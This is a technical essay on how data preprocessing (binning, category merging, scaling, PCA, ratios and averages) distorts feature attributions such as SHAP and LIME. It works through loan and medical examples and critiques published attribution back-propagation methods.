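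When ages are binned only for the explanation, the explanation correctly describes a pipeline that bins ages first, but the lender's decision came from a pipeline that doesn't. The explanation is therefore wrong about the decision the applicant wants to understand, even though every step of the calculation is right. Bins can also be chosen to make a protected attribute such as age look unimportant, and this manipulation is hard to spot because the calculation contains no error. Hwang, Bell and colleagues recommend that audits of machine-learning systems cover data preparation as well as the model.

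### Why high fidelity proves little

Hwang, Bell and colleagues checked whether their explanations still matched the model by measuring what they call fidelity, the share of people for whom the sign of the summed attributions matches the class the model originally predicted. For the bins designed to hide age, fidelity on ACS Income ranged from 88.6 per cent with two bins to 94.7 per cent with six. On Public Coverage it was between 94 and 98 per cent. For the merged races, it was at least 98 per cent on both tasks.

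We can learn almost nothing about age from these numbers, because the measure uses only the sign of a sum. Suppose age contributes −1.0 to an applicant's score and everything else contributes −0.5. The sum is −1.5, so the model refuses the loan. If binning reduces age's contribution to −0.25, the sum is −0.75, which still means refusal, so the explanation passes. It would also pass if it assigned all −1.5 to the applicant's occupation and nothing to age.

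Efficiency weakens the test further because it fixes the sum of the attributions however the credit is divided. If the analyst adds the baseline back, the sum shows only whether the binned input gets the same class as the original, so fidelity measures how often binning leaves the decision unchanged. If the analyst leaves the baseline out, as the paper's wording suggests, a positive sum means only that the score is above the baseline, which may not be the threshold for approval. Even if this measure is accepted, a fidelity of 88.6 per cent means that the attributions point to the wrong decision for about one person in nine. Checking the weight given to age would require changing the age and seeing how the prediction responds.

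### A replication with a noise check

Patel repeated the fixed-model experiment on other data, using a random forest trained on the 1994 UCI Adult census extract to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel explained the forest's predictions for 120 people before and after binning age, and ran each explanation several times with different random seeds to measure how much the attribution changes by chance. The median change from chance alone was about 0.04 percentage points of predicted probability. The table gives the results for KernelSHAP.

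| Age bins | Median change in attribution to age (percentage points) | Predicted class changed | Attribution changed beyond noise, class unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 2.15 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5 equal-width | 0.33 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10 equal-width | 0.12 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3 equal-count | 0.62 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5 equal-count | 0.36 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10 equal-count | 0.09 | 0.8% | 45% |

The last two columns confirm that an unchanged predicted class is poor evidence that the attributions are unchanged. With three equal-width bins, the predicted class stayed the same for about 94 per cent of people, but the attribution changed by more than the noise for nearly all of them. Accuracy across the whole test set also barely changed.

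The changes are small in absolute terms. The largest median change is about two percentage points of probability, which is 59 times the noise only because the noise is tiny. With ten bins, the change is around a tenth of a point. The rankings also hardly moved. The three most important features typically stayed the same under every set of bins, though with three equal-width bins age itself moved by at least one place for 80 per cent of people.

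This differs sharply from the large rank shifts in the earlier study. The difference may arise because Patel ranked 12 variables, without counting encoded columns separately, and kept the model fixed, or because the data and the type of model differed. Both studies support the conclusion that binning can change the weight of age while predictions stay nearly the same. How far age moves in a list of reasons depends on the model and the list's other entries, and neither study gives a rate that a lender could apply to its own system.

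Patel also trained a second forest on equal-count bins. It was almost as accurate as the first, but the attribution to age changed about twice as much as it did when the first forest received five equal-count bins. Two models of nearly equal accuracy can therefore use age quite differently, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new age values.

### Explanation methods that do their own binning

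The other method in Patel's experiment was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for random variations of a case, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME's attribution to age exceeded its own noise for only two of the six sets of bins, both with three bins. However, LIME's results varied more from run to run, which could hide an effect of the same size, and a straight line fitted across several bins tends to smooth out the steps between them, so this result doesn't show that LIME is more robust.

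LIME's default settings would also have spoiled the comparison, because LIME bins the data itself. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes how the version for tables divides each continuous variable into quartiles by default and then records only whether a value falls in the same quartile as the person's. Explaining a model of exact ages this way gives an importance for an age range, even if the lender never binned anything. Patel turned the setting off for the main experiment. With it on, LIME's linear model fitted the forest better, with a median R² of about 0.62 instead of 0.55. R² is the share of variation that a model accounts for, and software often reports it as a sign of quality, but here it rose because LIME was explaining coarser features.

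For images, explanation methods of this type nearly always merge pixels into regions and hide whole regions at a time, since changing a single pixel rarely affects a prediction. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how the choice of regions affects LIME explanations of a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many of these documents carry identification codes specific to their type, and earlier research had found that networks use the codes as a shortcut and lose accuracy when the codes are covered.

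Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. When they drew the regions around blocks of text, the code ranked as the most important region in 15 of them. When they used a standard method that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, the code ranked in the top five for only five of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. An analyst using the standard regions would probably have missed the shortcut.

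Those 15 documents favour the text blocks, because Telnoff and colleagues chose them for the result that the text blocks gave. They attribute the difference between the explanations to the colour-based regions, which merged the code with the background around it. The linear model's poor fit may also be a cause. Its R² averaged 0.22 with those regions, against 0.56 with the text blocks, so the coefficients for the colour-based regions described the network poorly. Both explanations covered the same network and document, and differed only in their units.

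Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, reached a similar conclusion for ordinary photographs. They tested more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 images and three networks, and scored each explanation by hiding the most or the least important pixels first and measuring how the prediction changed. The attribution formula had little effect. With the largest random samples, four formulas, including those of LIME and SHAP, scored between 24.0 and 25.8 per cent. The choice of regions, which most comparisons of methods ignore, had a much larger effect.

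### Scaling and encoding when the true effects are known

All of these studies compare explanations with one another, so they can reveal a change without revealing which version is right. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, avoided this by simulating data. They generated an outcome as a sum of separate effects plus noise,

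Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + ε

where g sets the shape of the effects: a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. They trained neural networks on 12 such variables of equal strength and measured how closely each method's attributions correlated with the true effects βⱼg(Xⱼ) over 1,000 test cases. They repeated each setting 200 times.

Researchers compared three ways of preprocessing continuous variables: leaving the values unchanged, dividing them by the largest absolute value, and standardizing them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Scaling barely affected the networks' accuracy, so differences in the attributions mostly reflect the attribution methods. Methods that use zero as their baseline did well on standardized data. With the other two kinds of preprocessing, they got worse and less consistent as the effects became less linear.

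The reason is that standardization sets every variable's average to zero, while under the other two options zero may be far from a typical value. If the relationship is linear, a distant baseline does little harm to the correlation, since moving the baseline adds the same constant to every attribution. If the relationship bends or jumps, the slope at a person's value is a poor guide to the difference in output between that value and a distant zero. Using each variable's average as the baseline largely fixed the problem. Methods that approximate Shapley values by averaging over many baselines did well under all three scalings. This fits the theorem that rescaling is harmless as long as the baseline is transformed in the same way.

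Methods that report only the slope of the prediction with respect to each variable failed under every scaling. For a straight-line effect, the slope is the same for everyone, so it can't show how much a particular person's value contributed. These methods were, however, very good at separating variables that mattered from those that did not.

Koenen and Wright compared one-hot and dummy encoding of categorical variables with label encoding, which numbers the categories, and binary encoding, which writes that number in binary with one column per digit. They summed the attributions of each variable's columns, which is reasonable here because the simulated effects don't interact. Label encoding worsened the results of methods with a zero baseline, because zero is then an arbitrary point on an invented scale. The correlations were high for all common encodings when the baselines were averages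 or the methods were Shapley-based. Koenen and Wright recommend one-hot encoding with standardization.

The evidence for that encoding is weaker than the evidence on scaling. With 12 categories per variable, the networks achieved an R² of 0.48 with one-hot encoding, 0.42 with binary and 0.37 with the other two. If a network learns the effects less well, its attributions will match them less well, however good the explanation method is. The simulations also leave out correlated variables and interactions, which are common in lending data and cause most of the problems with summed columns.

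Correlation also ignores any constant shift in the attributions. One of Koenen and Wright's examples has a variable with an average of 2 that adds its own value to the outcome. For a person whose value is 2, a baseline of zero gives an attribution of 2, and a baseline at the average gives 0. Both sets of attributions correlate perfectly with the true effect across people, but the variable could come first in this person's list of reasons under one baseline and last under the other.

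## Principal components, ratios and averages

Binning, merging and scaling act on one variable at a time, so an attribution to the resulting feature still refers to a single raw variable. An attribution to a principal component, ratio or average covers several raw variables. Researchers have published simple methods for dividing the attribution among them, but several of these methods give wrong answers even for a linear model with two variables.

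### What a component's loadings describe

Principal component analysis (PCA) builds weighted sums of the variables one at a time. Analysts usually standardize the variables first because, as *A Guide for Sparse PCA* notes, a sum of variables in different units has no definite meaning. The first component is the sum with the largest variance among all sums whose squared weights add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Analysts usually keep only the first few components.

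The weights are the component's loadings. If x now stands for the standardized variables and each column of the matrix W holds the loadings of one component, then

z = Wᵀx

*A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* uses "loadings" only for the numbers that rebuild the variables from the components, and "weights" for the numbers that compute the components. In ordinary PCA, both are the same numbers, W. Some software reports rescaled or rotated loadings, but these can't be used in the calculations below.

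For two standardized variables with a positive correlation, the components are always

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

whatever the variables measure. Height and weight have the same loadings as debt and number of loans. PCA never looks at the outcome or the model, so the loadings describe only how the variables vary together. "Component 1 mattered most" therefore names no raw variable. Both variables have the same loading on it, and the model may use either, both or mainly the difference between them.

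The drug-discovery study *Optimisation of peptides targeting reverse transcriptase HIV-1* reduced 70 yes/no indicators of how candidate molecules touch a viral enzyme to 30 components, then used SHAP to find the components most responsible for the model's predictions. A ranking of components doesn't show which contacts matter, which a chemist needs to know to redesign a molecule.

### Carrying credit back through the loadings

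*Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to trace a prediction back to the raw variables. The analyst attributes the prediction to the components, then divides each component's attribution among the variables in proportion to their loadings. Nguyen and colleagues say the result is approximate because PCA drops some components.

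A small example shows that this explanation can be wrong. Let x₁ be an applicant's debt and x₂ the number of her loans, both standardized, and let the model's output be x₁, so the number of loans has no effect. In terms of the components, the same model is (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The baseline is the average applicant, (0, 0), and this applicant is one standard deviation above average on both variables, so her input is (1, 1) and her components are z₁ = √2 and z₂ = 0. The first component therefore gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0. Splitting the first component's credit according to its loadings gives debt and number of loans ½ each, but the correct values are 1 and 0.

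PCA has dropped no information here, since both components are present and W is invertible. The method fails because the second component's credit of zero hides how the model uses it. The model adds z₂ to z₁ to cancel the number of loans, but this applicant's z₂ equals the baseline value, so the attributions don't show the cancellation.

| Model's output | Credit to component 1 | Credit to component 2 | Correct credit to x₁ | Correct credit to x₂ |
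|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

No rule based only on the component attributions and the loadings can be right for all three, because the inputs are the same in each case.

The coefficients do contain the missing information. If the model is linear, g(z) = a + βᵀz, then substituting z = Wᵀx gives

f(x) = a + (Wβ)ᵀx

Raw variable i has the coefficient γᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼβⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is its loading on component j. Its attribution is γᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is its baseline value. In the example, both β's are 1/√2, so the coefficient is ½ + ½ = 1 for debt and ½ − ½ = 0 for the number of loans, as it should be. This version of back-projection is exact for every linear model, however many components the analyst drops, because it only rewrites the pipeline in terms of the raw variables.

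Two recent biomedical studies mapped attributions, rather than coefficients, back to the original features. Myers, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Chronological age estimation from human microbiomes with transformer-based Robust Principal Component Analysis*, trained a neural network to estimate people's ages from the microbes on their skin or in their mouth or gut. To find out which microbes mattered, they multiplied each component's SHAP value by the microbe's loading and added up the products. In the example, this method gives x₁ and x₂ 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, although the attribution to be divided between them is only 1.

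The result can also depend on the sign of a component, which PCA leaves arbitrary because (x₂ − x₁)/√2 has the same variance as (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Suppose an applicant has average debt but an unusual number of loans, so her input is (0, 1). The model still outputs x₁, so her prediction equals the baseline's and both variables should get 0. The components get ½ and −½, and multiplying by the loadings gives 0 to debt and 0.71 to the number of loans. If the software returns the second component with the opposite sign, debt gets 0.71 and the number of loans gets 0. Many packages fix the sign by a convention, which makes the numbers reproducible but no more meaningful. Several of the microbes that Myers and colleagues highlight match earlier research on ageing, so the biology may well be right, but this calculation is poor evidence of how their network used those microbes.

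Nowakowska, Borkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Precision Medicine in Breast MRI*, used a variant that avoids the problem with signs. Their network graded how much contrast agent normal breast tissue takes up, using four principal components of 1,192 numerical features of each image slice. To score each feature, they multiplied its loading on each component by that component's Shapley value, squared the four products, added them up and took the square root. Squaring discards the sign of the loadings, so two variables whose loadings differ only in sign always get equal importance. In the two-variable example, x₁ and x₂ would tie for every applicant and every model.

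Nowakowska and colleagues trained a second network from different starting weights and found the same five leading descriptions. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the calculation used the same loadings both times.

### Units and dropped components

Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, gives two reasons for caution about PCA. A component has no unit, so it is unclear how a doctor should interpret a finding that the first component was the most informative. Each variable also contributes to several components, so it is hard to say precisely how much it contributed to the outcome. Salih concludes that PCA may be less appropriate in medicine when explanation matters more than performance.

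The first objection is correct about components, but for linear models neither difficulty applies to the pipeline as a whole. The sum over j in the formula for γᵢ adds up a variable's contributions from all the components, and dividing γᵢ by the variable's standard deviation restores the original unit. If the pipeline's risk score rises by 0.3 for each standard deviation of body weight, and a standard deviation is 15 kg, the score rises by 0.02 per kilogram. Salih wants patients to hear statements like this and says that standardization rules them out, but they remain possible as long as someone keeps the standard deviation.

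Dropping components causes a different problem. Suppose debt and number of loans have a correlation of 0.9. The first component then accounts for 95 per cent of the total variance, the minimum that Nguyen and colleagues keep in their experiments, so the lender drops the second. Refitting the model to predict x₁ from z₁ alone gives (x₁ + x₂)/2. The new model still accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in x₁, but the number of loans now affects the prediction as much as debt does.

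For the applicant at (1, 1), the correct attribution is now ½ to each variable. If default depends on debt alone, though, the number of loans now influences the prediction but not the outcome. Giving it half the credit describes the pipeline correctly but would mislead anyone who reads it as an explanation of what causes default. Dividing credit by loadings is still unreliable. For an applicant at (1, 0), it gives ¼ to each variable, although her number of loans equals the baseline and can't have contributed anything.

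The residual, the part of the data that the kept components miss, is just as hard to assign to variables. Suppose only z₁ is kept and an applicant's input is (2, 0), meaning very high debt and an average number of loans. The best reconstruction from z₁ is (1, 1), so the error is equally large for both variables, even though only her debt is unusual. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, produced the same effect with data on 11 characteristics of cars. After training PCA with eight components, Takeishi replaced one value at a time with an extreme one and checked which variable had the largest error. In one case Takeishi altered the car's weight, but engine size had the largest error. Shapley values of the total error, with the 11 characteristics as players, identified the altered variable more reliably.

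### What nonlinear models lose

A nonlinear model has no fixed coefficients to carry back. Its slopes at a given point do carry back exactly, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because the chain rule of calculus gives

∇f(x) = W∇g(z)

where ∇ denotes the list of slopes with respect to each input. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas an attribution has to account for the whole distance from the baseline.

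The model z₁z₂ equals (x₁² − x₂²)/2 in raw variables. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0. Both components get an attribution of 0, because z₂ is 0 at both points and the product stays 0 whichever component changes first. The raw variables don't interact, so their attributions are their own terms, ½ and −½. Any method that divides or multiplies the components' attributions will return 0 for both raw variables. The model's slopes in the raw variables at (1, 1) are 1 and −1, so multiplying them by the distance from the baseline gives attributions with the right signs but twice the right size.

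To get correct values, the analyst has to change the raw inputs and run the whole pipeline on them. The loadings are part of T, which stays fixed after training, so changing the inputs doesn't disturb the components. Nguyen and colleagues object that it does, which would be true if the software recomputed the loadings for every changed input.

Nguyen and colleagues' solution is to build PCA into the network, so that SHAP can attribute predictions directly to the raw variables. The loadings serve as the starting weights of the first layer, which stays frozen for 30 rounds of training and then trains with the other layers for another 170. The researchers also note that a network whose first layer stays frozen throughout performs the same as one trained on components. These two networks compute the same function, so an analyst could also run SHAP on the raw inputs of the older design, which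 trains on components. Once the first layer changes, the network is a different model. Their comparison of explanations on heart data with 44 variables therefore sets one model's raw variables against another model's components, and doesn't show that the older design is harder to explain.

Some versions of PCA have no loadings. Kernel PCA computes a component from a case's similarity to each training case, so the component is a nonlinear function of the raw variables. *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP* (2026) therefore treats the component's score as the prediction and attributes it to the raw inputs, which are the intensities of molecular emission lines from a galaxy. This is a sound way to learn why a component is high at a particular spot. It does not explain how a further model that uses the component depends on the raw inputs, and multiplying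 that model's attributions by the component's would repeat the mistake described above.

### Summaries that many records share

Totals, means and slopes are also weighted sums, but they usually replace many records with one or two numbers, none of which corresponds to a single raw value. A slope fitted to five monthly balances weights them by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A balance that rises steadily from $100 to $140 has a slope of $10 a month, and so does one that stays at $100 for four months and then jumps to $150. Because the middle month has a weight of zero, changing its balance to $5,000 would not change the slope. An engineer or loan officer would notice that spike on a chart of the balances, but it has no effect on a model that receives only the slope.

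If the model is linear, multiplying the slope's coefficient by these five weights gives a coefficient for each month, just as multiplying a component's coefficient by its loadings gives a coefficient for each variable. The lender needs to know which records went into the summary. Ratios have no fixed weights, so computing attributions through them takes more work.

None of this is possible with only z and g. If two raw inputs x and x′ have the same features, T(x) = T(x′), then every explanation computed from z and g is the same for both, but the correct explanations in raw variables can still differ. For example, the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 outputs 1 for an applicant at (2, 0) and for one at (0, 2). Compared with a baseline of (0, 0), all the credit belongs to x₁ in the first case and to x₂ in the second. A better explanation method can't recover this difference, because the features don't contain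 the information.

The debt-to-income ratio has the same limit. The applicant from the opening example, who owes $2,000 a month, and the household that owes $4,000 both have a ratio of 0.40. Suppose the baseline is someone who owes $1,250 and earns $5,000, for a ratio of 0.25. The applicant has the same income as the baseline, so her debt accounts for the whole difference in ratio. The household earns twice as much as the baseline, which by itself lowers the ratio, so its debt must account for more than the whole difference. A lender can't distinguish these two cases from the ratio alone.

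The formula for the ratio isn't quite enough to explain one person's prediction either. It only narrows the possibilities to pairs in which debt is two fifths of income, so the lender also needs that person's actual debt and income. Once the lender has T, g and x, it can calculate how the pipeline depends on the raw variables.

### Why the formula doesn't settle causes

The effect of changing the total or the ratio in the world is a separate question. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with a hypothetical example. Researchers find that total cholesterol is related to heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The table gives the risk of heart disease and the share of the population for each combination of low or high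 LDL and HDL in the example.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Setting someone's total to medium can therefore produce a risk of 10 per cent or 80 per cent, depending on which part is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They say that without further information, the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects. A randomized trial would not expose the problem, because it would measure only the effect of the particular diet or drug used, and its data would not show that another way of reaching the same total might do the opposite.

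Suppose a model receives only the total. Its best prediction for people with a medium total is their average risk, 61 per cent, although nobody in that group has a risk near that figure. For a low total it predicts 40 per cent. An analyst who knows how the total depends on HDL and LDL can correctly explain that lowering whichever part is high reduces the pipeline's predicted risk from 61 to 40 per cent. The real risk falls from 80 to 40 per cent for a patient with high LDL, but rises from 10 to 40 per cent for a patient with high HDL. The explanation of the pipeline is correct for both patients, but acting on it would harm the patient with high HDL.

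The effect of a total is sometimes unambiguous. In a second version of the example, the risk depends only on the total, so it doesn't matter which part changes. Even then, the effect on another disease, which HDL alone causes, still depends on how the total changes. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, give the general condition for linear effects. Let the total be A = Σⱼ αⱼAⱼ, and let each part Aⱼ change the outcome by βⱼ per unit. Changing A by one unit has the same effect however the parts change only if

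βⱼ = ταⱼ for every j

for some number τ. With years of education as the total, this would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises later wages as much as an extra year of high school.

If a model receives the total but no other information about its parts, its predictions always meet the condition because they respond only to A, so knowing T is enough to explain f. Real outcomes need not meet it. If the model receives both total cholesterol and HDL, even an attribution to the features needs careful interpretation, since changing HDL while holding the total fixed implies an opposite change in LDL.

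Averages behave the same way. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) gives an example of an average over two units. Changing the first unit's value by 1 changes its outcome by 2, while changing the second unit's value has no effect. Lowering the average by 1 therefore lowers the average outcome by 1 if both units fall equally, by 2 if only the first falls, and by 0 if only the second does. The effect of lowering the average is well defined once the analyst specifies that every unit shifts by the same amount. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) similarly proposes, for cholesterol, that a causal model should state which interventions it covers, such as a set of diets that all have comparable effects on LDL and HDL.

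Averages over groups of people can also hide how two variables are related among individuals. Huang considers three districts of equal size and two yes/no variables, such as renting a home and having missed a payment. The respective shares are 20 and 30 per cent in the first district, 50 and 50 in the second, and 80 and 70 in the third. These shares are perfectly correlated across districts, but the correlation among individuals could be anywhere from −0.33 to +0.87, so renters might even be less likely than owners to miss a payment. A model trained on the district shares could predict them perfectly, and a correct explanation of it would still not show a lender whether applicants who rent are more likely to miss payments.

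## Computing attributions for the raw inputs

A lender that has kept an applicant's raw record x, the transformation T and the model g can calculate how much her debt and her income each contributed to a prediction. It can treat the whole pipeline as the model and vary the raw inputs. It can attribute the prediction to the features and then pass those attributions back through the transformation. Or it can divide each feature's attribution equally among the raw variables behind it, as some commercial software does by default. All three methods preserve the total attribution, but they can divide it very differently between debt and income.

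Suppose an applicant pays $2,000 a month on her debts and earns $4,000. The baseline is a person who pays $1,000 and earns $5,000. In hundreds of dollars, debt goes from 10 to 20 and income from 50 to 40, so the debt-to-income ratio goes from 0.2 to 0.5. If the lender's risk score is 100 times the ratio, the score goes from 20 to 50, which leaves an increase of 30 points to divide between debt and income.

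### Treating the pipeline as the model

The Shapley formula needs the score for every mixture of the two people's raw values. With two variables there are four mixtures.

| Debt | Income | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (baseline) | 50 (baseline) | 0.20 | 20 |
| 20 (applicant) | 50 (baseline) | 0.40 | 40 |
| 10 (baseline) | 40 (applicant) | 0.25 | 25 |
| 20 (applicant) | 40 (applicant) | 0.50 | 50 |

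If debt changes first, the score goes from 20 to 40 to 50, so debt adds 20 points and income adds 10. If income changes first, the score goes from 20 to 25 to 50, so income adds 5 points and debt adds 25. The averages are 22.5 points for debt and 7.5 for income. The order matters because the same extra debt raises the ratio more when income is lower.

Now suppose the model outputs a decision instead of a score, with 1 for a refusal if the ratio exceeds 0.35 and 0 otherwise. For the four rows of the table, the outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The ratio exceeds 0.35 only with the applicant's debt, whichever income is used. In both orders, the output changes exactly when debt changes, so debt gets an attribution of 1 and income gets 0.

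That result holds only for this baseline. If the baseline is instead someone who pays $1,500 and earns $5,000, a ratio of 0.3, either change alone would cause a refusal, because the ratio would be 0.4 with the applicant's debt and 0.375 with her income. Whichever variable changes first gets all the credit, so each gets ½ on average across the two orders. To compare her with many people, a lender repeats the calculation for each of them and averages the results.

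This method only requires running the pipeline, so it works for any T and g. Hwang, Lee and colleagues give KernelSHAP a single scikit-learn object that combines the preprocessing and the model, so they can explain decision trees and neural networks with the same code. However, fast exact methods such as TreeSHAP can't be used, because they work directly on the trees and don't account for T.

### Passing attributions back through the stages

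*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) presents a faster method for pipelines in which one model's outputs are another model's inputs. The method's central step, the generalized rescale rule, extends a rule that an earlier method, DeepLIFT, applied to the layers of a neural network.

The rule compares one case x with one baseline b. For a pipeline with a single transformation, the analyst first attributes the model's output to the features. Let ψⱼ be the credit that feature j receives. The analyst then attributes the change in each feature, Tⱼ(x) − Tⱼ(b), to the raw variables. Let φᵢ(Tⱼ) be the part of that change due to raw variable i. The attribution for raw variable i is

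Σⱼ ψⱼ · φᵢ(Tⱼ) / (Tⱼ(x) − Tⱼ(b))

So if debt accounts for three quarters of the change in the ratio, it gets three quarters of the ratio's credit.

Longer pipelines repeat this step. Let h₁, …, h_k be the stages in order, and let fᵢ be the output after stage i. The recursion starts at the last stage and works back:

ψᵏ = φ̂(h_k, x, b)

ψⁱ = φ̂(hᵢ, x, b) · [ ψⁱ⁺¹ ⊘ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(b)) ], for i = k − 1, …, 1

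Here φ̂(hᵢ, x, b) is a table of attributions for one stage, with a row for each of the stage's inputs and a column for each of its outputs. The symbol ⊘ means entry-by-entry division, with the result set to 0 wherever the denominator is 0. The last result, ψ¹, contains the attributions for the raw inputs. Any attribution method that satisfies efficiency can be used for a single stage. Chen, Lundberg and Lee use TreeSHAP for trees, DeepLIFT for neural networks and the exact formula for linear models.

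Efficiency also preserves the total. In the table for stage i, each column adds up to the change in one output, and the rule divides that output's credit by the same change. The two cancel, so ψⁱ has the same total as ψⁱ⁺¹. The total at the last stage is f(x) − f(b), so the attributions for the raw inputs also add up to f(x) − f(b). Setting 0/0 to 0 doesn't affect this, because an output that hasn't changed has no credit to pass on.

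In the loan example, the first stage computes the ratio. Its exact Shapley values come from the ratio column of the table above. Debt adds 0.20 or 0.25 to the ratio, depending on which input changes first, for an average of 0.225. Income adds 0.10 or 0.05, for an average of 0.075. The two averages add up to the full change of 0.3.

When the score is 100 times the ratio, the ratio's credit is 30, and dividing that by 0.3 gives 100. Debt gets 100 × 0.225 = 22.5 and income gets 100 × 0.075 = 7.5, the same as before. When the model outputs a decision, the ratio's credit is 1, and dividing that by 0.3 gives about 3.33. Debt gets 3.33 × 0.225 ≈ 0.75 and income gets 3.33 × 0.075 ≈ 0.25, although the correct values are 1 and 0.

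The rule goes wrong here because it runs g only on the end ratios, 0.2 and 0.5, and not on 0.25 or 0.4. It would therefore give 0.75 and 0.25 for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5. The correct division gives debt all the credit if the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.4, and half otherwise. Averaged over all thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, debt's correct share is 0.75, so the rule is right on average but wrong for every individual threshold. Boosted trees consist of many such thresholds, so this kind of error is likely to be common in credit models.

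If the model after the transformation is linear, the rule normally gives the exact answer, because the Shapley value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the Shapley values. Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove this for pipelines in which every stage is linear, but they overlook the case in which a feature has the same value for x and b. For example, a household with a debt of 20 and an income of 100 has a ratio of 0.2, the same as the baseline's. Its debt and income are both higher than the baseline's, and their effects cancel out, so the correct attributions are +15 for debt and −15 for income. The rule sets 0/0 to 0 and therefore gives 0 to both.

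The same thing happens in the earlier example with two principal components, where the rule gives debt and number of loans ½ each instead of 1 and 0, even though every stage is linear. Replacing 0/0 with the model's slope would fix the problem for linear models. Averaging over many baselines also helps, because exact ties are rare for ratios and components. Ties are more common for features with few possible values, such as a count of late payments across several accounts.

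### Splitting each feature's credit equally

H2O Driverless AI is commercial software that builds features and models automatically, often combining several columns into one feature. By default, it reports Shapley values for the original columns using a method called "naive Shapley". H2O.ai's guide *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page* explains that the software divides a feature's Shapley value equally among the columns used to build that feature. If a feature made from age and income has a Shapley value of 5, each column gets 2.5.

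That guide covers version 1.10, but the company's page *Driverless AI prior releases* lists 2.5 as the current version, so users of newer versions may need to check which method produced their reports. H2O.ai also offers the equal split in a separate Python library. A notebook for that library, *Original Feature Importance Explainer for MOJO Models (Naive Shapley method) Demo*, applies the method to credit-card default data and describes it as fast and run by default. The resulting table ranks 22 original columns to several decimal places but does not mark which values came from splitting a combined feature.

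In the loan example, debt and income get 15 points each for the score and 0.5 each for the decision. The table compares the three methods, with debt's attribution first and income's second.

| Model and applicant | Whole pipeline | Rescale rule | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × ratio; debt 20, income 40 | 22.5 and 7.5 | 22.5 and 7.5 | 15 and 15 |
| Refusal if ratio exceeds 0.35; debt 20, income 40 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
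| 100 × ratio; debt 20, income 100 | +15 and −15 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

H2O.ai says that the equal split assumes the inputs to a transformation are independent, but independence isn't enough to justify it. If the applicant had the baseline income of 50, the score would rise by 20 points, all because of her debt. The equal split would still attribute 10 of those points to income, even if debt and income were independent in the population. The method ignores how far each variable is from its baseline, and it can't give two variables in the same feature attributions with opposite signs.

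An equal split matches the Shapley value in one common case, where a feature is 1 only when two conditions both hold and neither holds for the baseline. The split is also harmless when every feature comes from a single column. H2O.ai's library documentation, *Explainers*, notes that the naive values should match the values for the transformed features when feature engineering is off. Driverless AI can also run KernelSHAP on the original columns, but users have to turn this on.

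### Tests of the rescale rule

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested their rule on a pipeline that recognises handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on images of digits and removed its last layer. They then used the 100 outputs of the layer before it as features for boosted trees that predict whether a digit is a zero. These features have no obvious meaning, so a useful explanation has to refer to pixels.

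They compared the rule with KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, another method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. For each method, they replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest positive attributions with average values and measured how far the prediction fell. They also did the reverse for negative attributions. Over 20 random sets of five images, the rescale rule did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME, and it was about ten times faster than KernelSHAP, the next fastest. KernelSHAP may have been at a disadvantage because its software's default regularization removes small attributions. In a 2021 preprint of the same paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that this may explain its uneven results.

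Their second pipeline imitates a lender that buys scores from other companies. The data come from real applicants for home equity credit lines, and the outcome is whether they repaid within two years. Of the 22 variables, three about when the applicant opened accounts go into a "fraud score" from boosted trees. Nine others, mostly about late payments and length of credit history, go into a "credit score" from a neural network. A third model, for the bank, receives the two scores and the remaining ten variables. Both scores actually predict repayment, because the data contain no fraud cases. The final model is only moderately accurate, ranking a good borrower above a bad one about 68 per cent of the time.

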